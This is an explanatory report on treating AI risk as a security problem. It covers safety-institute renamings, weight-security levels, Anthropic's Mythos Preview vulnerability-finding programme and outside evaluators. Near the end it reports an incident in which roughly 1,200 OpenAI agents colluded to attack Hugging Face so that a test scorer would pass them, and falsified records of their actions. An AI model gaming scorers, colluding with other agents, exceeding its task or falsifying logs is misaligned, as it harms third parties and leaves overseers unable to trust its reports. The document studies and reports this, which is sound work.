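|---|---|---|
| **Mass destruction becomes easy** | Homemade nuclear bombs | A freely available model that can guide almost anyone through making a pandemic virus |
| **Powerful actors gain from dangerous acts** | Nuclear forces that favour whoever strikes first | States that race to superintelligence because each fears losing |
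| **Many people gain from slightly harmful acts** | Global warming several times worse than expected | Firms that each hand a little more control to AI until people cannot take it back |
| **A technology has a hidden danger** | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A superintelligence that passes every test and then proves to be misaligned |

Bostrom counts a disaster as a hidden danger, the last row, only if well-coordinated people would also have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risk. He imagines the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, learning that a test had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and that ten years of study would settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get one first, and Bostrom would attribute the resulting disaster to their incentives. By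 the same standard, a catastrophe caused by today's frontier companies would mostly belong in the second row, since their leaders know about the danger and say that competition keeps them from slowing down.

The two ideas of vulnerability lead to different priorities. Someone looking for flaws should test more models, report what they find and help developers fix it. Someone who thinks the world is vulnerable should care much less about a clean test result, because another developer may build the same capability without testing it. Bostrom thinks one actor's caution would do almost nothing when destruction is easy or when many people each do a little harm, and may not help much in a race between states. The effects of publication also differ, since the details of a patched flaw help other engineers, but a recipe for homemade nuclear bombs would itself be a catastrophe.

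Bostrom's general remedies are far more drastic than patching. The first is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings. If it cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. He leaves out most of the arguments against both remedies and warns readers not to conclude that those arguments are weak.

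He also partly supports restraint. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but that people can slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. The order of inventions matters even if all of them eventually arrive, so it can help to "buy a little time". Both campaigners for a halt to frontier AI and researchers who build defences can appeal to this principle.

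Frontier AI has features of both kinds of vulnerability. A company can correct a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on the best closed model may therefore provide about half a year before similar abilities are available without them.

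### From safety institutes to security and standards

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the new name was meant to reflect, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and was to work with the defence ministry's scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

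Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, dealt with bias. He added that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so the institute continued to study misalignment after it stopped working on bias.

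Some of the press thought the change went further. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop working on AI risks, bias and free speech to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explained that safety had also covered misinformation and the effects of AI on society. But the institute has since published a large study of how AI persuades people, and it evidently still considers loss of control a risk. In November 2026 its directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this.

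On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" but did not add "security". In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the job he gave the centre was largely about national security.

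The centre was to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden backdoors in the AI of America's adversaries. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its place in NIST, the US standards agency. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and try to ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards. The announcement mentioned neither bias nor loss of control. Risks from superintelligence would be hard to include as "demonstrable", since nobody can demonstrate what a system will do before it exists. However, the attack on Hugging Face has made some forms of misalignment easy to demonstrate.

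Critics and supporters disagreed about how much this mattered. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Both have a point, because the centre kept testing for dangerous capabilities while taking on the promotion of American industry. Those roles fit together awkwardly, since an office that represents an industry abroad has a reason to avoid embarrassing it at home.

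Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, worried that the British change would bring too little security. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could let AI systems into military use before they were ready. She thought the systems' flaws could not easily be patched, and that evaluators should be kept independent of partnerships with industry. The British announcement gave her some grounds for concern, since it included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of Claude in public services.

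### What security experts bring

Security experts begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A criminal who wants to jailbreak a model for a fraud and a state that wants to steal its weights require different defences. To write a threat model, an organisation must also name the danger it is guarding against, which should make it harder to confuse one sense of security with another. The experts then test the defences by attacking them. This suits AI better than checking that a model works as intended under normal conditions, because both criminals and misaligned models may seek out conditions that the designers neglected.

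Ortega compares frontier AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, where governments already collect reports of incidents. Under his proposal, a developer would have to prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model and report any later incidents to a government agency. The agency would then help revise the developer's safety and security procedures.

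The other gain is political. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests policies that such governments might want for their own reasons. For example, monitoring AI capabilities helps a government defend itself against foreign threats, and preparing for a large cyberattack also makes it readier for more extreme dangers. She insists that the benefits must be genuine and warns against advocating safety policies under false pretences. Honesty is also practical, because a government that funds testing only to catch criminals may stop funding it once crime seems under control.

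### Whose security?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat. The idea comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. They argue that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority describes it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures and the audience accepts that description, so security is not an objective condition. The theory does not imply that the threat is imaginary. It also applies to campaigners for a halt, who say that superintelligence could kill everyone and ask for an exceptional prohibition.

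*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 statements by government agencies, scientific and technical organisations and the media. It finds that some describe threats from particular adversaries, which can justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks that ordinary regulation can prevent. The statements also differ on whether AI endangers one country or all of humanity.

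*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, discusses the difference between national and human survival. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because appeals to national security prevailed over appeals to the security of humanity. Appeals to national security, like the belief that rivals will never stop, can help create the contest they describe. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, likewise denies that AI's move into national security is inevitable. But this argument gives too much weight to words, because a government that expects AI to decide the next war has a reason to race whatever language people use.

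Rivalry with China can also become an excuse to avoid regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Amazon, for example, told the US government that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served the country's security. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Krasodomski wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

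Governments that use the same words about AI risk may still mean different things by them. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms tend to appear within 15 words of each other in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. The American texts included an executive order that Trump has since revoked, so the results describe his government less well. They are still a reason for caution about the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on, since the two sides may have different dangers in mind.

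Treating AI as a matter of national security also encourages secrecy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people who can use a technology and read the research judge it partly by experience. If governments move AI development behind security barriers, people lose that experience and abstract stories about threats become easier to believe. Secrecy can also divide allies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute waited 17 days to regain access.

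Describing AI risk as a security problem leaves out harms such as discrimination because they have no attacker. A biased system that refuses someone a loan threatens neither the state nor humanity, and intelligence agencies have no special skill in finding it. The British government at least assigned such harms to other officials, but its best-known AI testers stopped focusing on them.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues more broadly that AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and existential risk to set their own standards of acceptable danger. It contrasts this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr thought experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. During a real arms race, he proposed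 limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Khlaaf and West call existential risk speculative, but applying Starr's limit to it gives the most striking result. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is over 1% a year for each person, or about 100 times Starr's limit. A regulator who accepted both figures would not let development continue as it is, so traditional safety engineering may support a halt more than it supports the companies that use its vocabulary.

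### Can anyone secure a superintelligence?

Nate Soares of MIRI objects that talk of security makes the problem sound more manageable than it is. In July 2026 he criticised *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories wanted the option to buy time to "develop security measures", among other things. "What good are security measures?" he asked, in remarks that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares thinks such measures will be futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest, with AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Defenders have to anticipate what an attacker might try, and they cannot expect to do that against a system that is far more capable than they are and still improving.

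He also complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" had two meanings. Readers would think of models that escape from tests and hack other companies, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice, because fewer people would have signed a letter with plainer wording.

Zvi says security measures help on the margin, and that the letter presents them as necessary, not sufficient. They can also provide more time. Guarding model weights keeps thieves from joining the race, and containing today's agents lets researchers study misaligned behaviour before it becomes too dangerous to study. Many of the nearer dangers come from systems well short of superintelligence. Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better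 defences would help against such attacks whatever happens later.

Soares is probably right about superintelligence. The directors of the UK AI Security Institute told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Soares's objection is much weaker when applied to protecting people from the models of 2026. The value of the extra time depends on how developers use it. If a company treats each successful defence as permission to train a more capable model, security measures will speed up its progress towards a system they cannot contain.

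## Protecting models and the systems they could attack

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the model without the safeguards around it, so a careful company gains little from its lead if it can't protect the weights.

The entry model gives a rough estimate of how much theft matters. In that model, a company with half its rivals' risk and a 25% chance of being first to build advanced AI cut the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. Suppose that, if the company wins, thieves have an even chance of stealing its model, and that a stolen model is as dangerous as a rival's. The overall risk falls only to 18.75%. The company then does more harm than good once it raises its rivals' risk by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 without theft.

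Theft would also make a halt harder to enforce. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so stolen copies could stay in use even if all training stopped.

### Five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the usual scale for this kind of protection. It defines five security levels by the type of attacker each should withstand, and estimates the people, time and money behind each kind of attack.

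| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| **3** | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| **4** | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
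| **5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at level 3 could keep out criminal gangs and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack, and a thief needs only one to work. Nevo and colleagues advise companies to keep the weights on a few machines, give fewer employees access, and pay outside experts to attempt a theft.

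*Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, points out that companies don't publish their security levels, but their published policies give some idea. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model, designed to stop criminals and most other attackers without state backing. The standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, so it fell somewhat short of RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending level 2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. In 2025, then, both companies were mostly preparing for thieves less capable than the states that would most want their models.

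Security has probably improved since. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, though they did not say which attackers they could now withstand. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that a company would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach level 5. The SL5 Task Force is trying to work out how a company could get there sooner. Strict security also slows a company's own researchers, who use the weights every day, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to put it off. A government could weaken that reason by requiring the same level of security from every frontier company.

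Securing the weights would not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how for improving AI systems, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A rival that learns an idea still has to pay for the training, so the company loses less than if it lost the model. But it will lose part of its lead however well it guards the weights.

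### Defensive acceleration

Organisations can also protect the systems that a stolen or misaligned model might attack. Bostrom proposed slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, a principle known as differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built on this principle in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and called his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wanted people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving any central authority much more power. That condition rules out the kind of mass surveillance that Bostrom considered. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses, launched a programme for defensive start-ups in 2024.

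Biosecurity has some of the clearest examples. Better air filters work against airborne microbes that nobody has identified yet, and so do lamps that kill germs with a type of ultraviolet light that appears safe for people. Testing sewage for genetic material can reveal an outbreak before many patients reach a hospital. In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find flaws before criminals do, or rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of error.

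Somebody has to buy and maintain a filter for each building, whereas a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. But a filter protects against many threats at once, while a typical fix removes one known flaw. Rewriting a program in a safer language is more like installing a filter, since it can prevent flaws that nobody has looked for.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, does not think defence is always enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that the world might need a way to impose a temporary halt by cutting its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time, if weaker measures looked inadequate. Campaigners for a halt can also support most defensive work, because measures such as installing air filters don't require training frontier models. Cybersecurity is harder for them because its most powerful new defensive tool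 came from a frontier company.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The company gave defenders access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that the abilities that make such a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for repairing software. The *Project Glasswing* page describes the aim as giving defenders of important infrastructure "a head start".

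The first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Starting with large suppliers made sense because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

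Anthropic did not expect the head start to last. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the best defensive tools, far more than the 200 or so in the programme.

OpenAI faced a similar decision less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. On 1 September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. If models that anyone can download trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for other frontier models, they caught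 up with it between August and November.

### Found, reported and fixed

The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

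Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can track only this part of the work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly, and those fixes never appear in Anthropic's public record.

The next table compares figures from May and November. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the message in which Coopersmith (2026) announced the new record to other security specialists. The November figures come from the record itself, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

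| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched, as far as Anthropic knows** | 97 | 629 |
| **Reported, with no known patch** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check are false alarms, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch.

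Almost 33,000 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. People have to confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is and write a report, and Anthropic relies on six outside security firms for most of this work. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest assessment. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at this security company, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 of them added since September. Anthropic's headline figure is almost three times as high, at 629. Garrity also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is unfair to the maintainers because nobody had told them about most of those flaws.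 His point about duplicates, which rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, is stronger. Some flaws presumably waited so long that somebody else found them first.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because the flaws were fixed early, because attackers did not yet have a model as good as Mythos Preview, or because nobody noticed some of the attacks.

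To relieve its reviewers, Anthropic introduced a tool in October that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had assessed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor ones. Anthropic says that 94.2% of findings are valid. That rate covers findings that people, mostly at the outside firms, have reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will probably never fix. A busy volunteer would find it much too optimistic for deciding which reports deserve attention.

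Anthropic has tried to help fix flaws as well as find them. According to SecurityWeek, in August it began using a newer model, Mythos 5, in a product that scans customers' code and suggests fixes, which a person must approve. It also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) reports that the grants will support patching, ways to automate it, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Those designs could do the most good, because each one removes many flaws without a separate report for each. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, and volunteer maintainers need time more than anything else.

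### Patches that nobody installs, and patches that break things

A patch protects only the computers that have it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) cites Microsoft figures showing that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). The figures come from different samples, and attackers never exploit most flaws, but when they do exploit one, they probably often start before half of the affected business devices have the update.

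Installing patches faster has its own risks, because a change that fixes one program can stop another from working. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports former security officials' warnings that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime.

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 made this risk much more visible. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on 17 November.

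The link between the outages and AI is well supported only for the NSA. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said that AI had not caused it. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that banks also reportedly blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found, though JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that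 the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

Even one such failure at the NSA is significant, because the agency has far more security expertise than a hospital or a town council. Some organisations have good reasons to update slowly, such as needing to test the patch first or running equipment that they can't safely switch off.

### Flaws in the mathematics

Some flaws, such as those in cryptographic methods, need more than a patch. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for attackers to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two advances by researchers using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of a very widely used cipher. Neither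 affected any system in use. Finding a weakness in a method like HAWK before anyone depends on it is one of the best results defensive research can have.

In a more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not publish their methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings did not affect the US government's newer, post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

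A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, so patching one program isn't enough. Organisations have to replace the method itself, and computers that exchange messages have to support the same replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Both companies are rich and knew about the problem before almost anyone else, so if they need months, smaller organisations with old equipment will surely need longer.

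The timing could have been much worse, since governments had already approved replacements. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (code-breaking), because the world was already changing its encryption methods. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends, which would leave defenders with nothing to switch to.

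### Can defence keep pace?

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check reports, write patches and install them. Defence works best where one well-staffed organisation controls the code and can update its users' devices automatically, as Mozilla can with Firefox. Such an organisation can also scan new software before releasing it, which attackers can't do. Defence works worst where a volunteer maintains the code, thousands of other products include it, and some of those products no longer receive updates.

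Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage once developers routinely remove flaws before release. That may well happen with new software, but the company also warns of new risks until then, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

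Two of the most prominent signatories were also building the models that make such attacks easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent that attack. The companies also profit from the remedy because they sell AI tools for defence.

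Their best answer is that somebody else would have found the same flaws. In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this, though both had unreleased frontier models that an adversary might not match for some time. If other developers were 6 to 12 months behind Mythos Preview, giving it to defenders first was clearly better than releasing it to everyone or leaving the flaws for someone else to find.

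But the answer is a better argument for early access than for building such models as fast as possible. Defenders mostly needed time, and a company that gives them a head start shortens it if its progress makes rivals hurry. Its own next model can also find flaws that the last one missed. Anthropic was already using Mythos 5 by August, and in November maintainers still had more than 4,000 reports with no known patch. A developer could wait for repairs to catch up before training a model with stronger cyber abilities. In December Anthropic and OpenAI promised faster migration and stronger safeguards, but did not promise to wait.

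## Outside evaluators and the access they depend on

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards around their most capable models. Outsiders can check such claims only if the companies give them access, because most of the evidence is in unreleased models, training records and staff knowledge.

### How an evaluation works

An outside evaluation usually begins when the company invites an evaluator. They agree on the questions, the material the evaluator will see, the time available and the rules for publishing. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its earlier pilots.

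An evaluator may measure what a model can do, look for signs that it would act against its developers, or attack the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. Some evaluators also review a company's written argument that its models are safe enough.

Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Many risks depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can judge from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late.

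The rules for publishing outside reviews vary a lot. In October 2026 three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's account of its misalignment risks after seeing only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it blocked other, less favourable reviews. Under the terms of METR's next reviews, in November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on what was removed.

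When an outside evaluation goes badly, the company decides how to respond, and the evaluator's main sanction is publicity. In May 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One problem was a survey of how people used the company's model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR was criticising the report's argument and did not find that the risk was high.

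### Three kinds of evaluator

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Donations; as a rule it takes no payment from companies for assessments, but accepts free use of their models | Began with charitable grants; also offers a monitoring product | Government budget |
| **Legal powers** | None | None | Not a regulator; relies on agreements with developers |
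| **Access in late 2026** | Six staff inside Anthropic; two assessments planned at OpenAI | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months | Tests models before release |

Free use of a company's models can be worth a lot. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits while investigating the Hugging Face attack. It could not have spent the credits on salaries, but the work would have been much harder without them.

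The British institute does not need to please donors or customers, but its access has also been fragile. Its 17-day wait in September 2026 showed that a government evaluator can lose access because of another government's request, even if the company does not object to its work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them fuller records, after they had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

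METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Roughly 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

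The agents' reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR did not report that they planned to seize power. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the most extreme fears about misalignment, but strong evidence that a large group of agents can pursue an unwanted aim together and try to hide it. The falsified records also matter for evaluation, because investigators rely on such records to find out what agents did.

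The investigation had serious limits. It did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version.

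METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected its "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but it shows how an evaluator that depends on invitations may soften a report without anyone asking it to.

METR has since set out what a proper investigation of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR's August investigation mostly established what the agents had done, and these methods might explain why they did it.

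Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, besides OpenAI's partial pause that summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this kind of training, a model learns by earning rewards for its results. OpenAI has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, and has brought in more outside assessors. METR did not investigate OpenAI's remedies, so its report is not evidence that they work.

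### How fast Anthropic is moving

In its next large investigation, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

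They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| **METR's overall judgement** | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
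| **Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025** | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **The same data, analysed in other ways** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **With other developers' models included** | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

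METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic is really moving twice as fast as before, then by that estimate it would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

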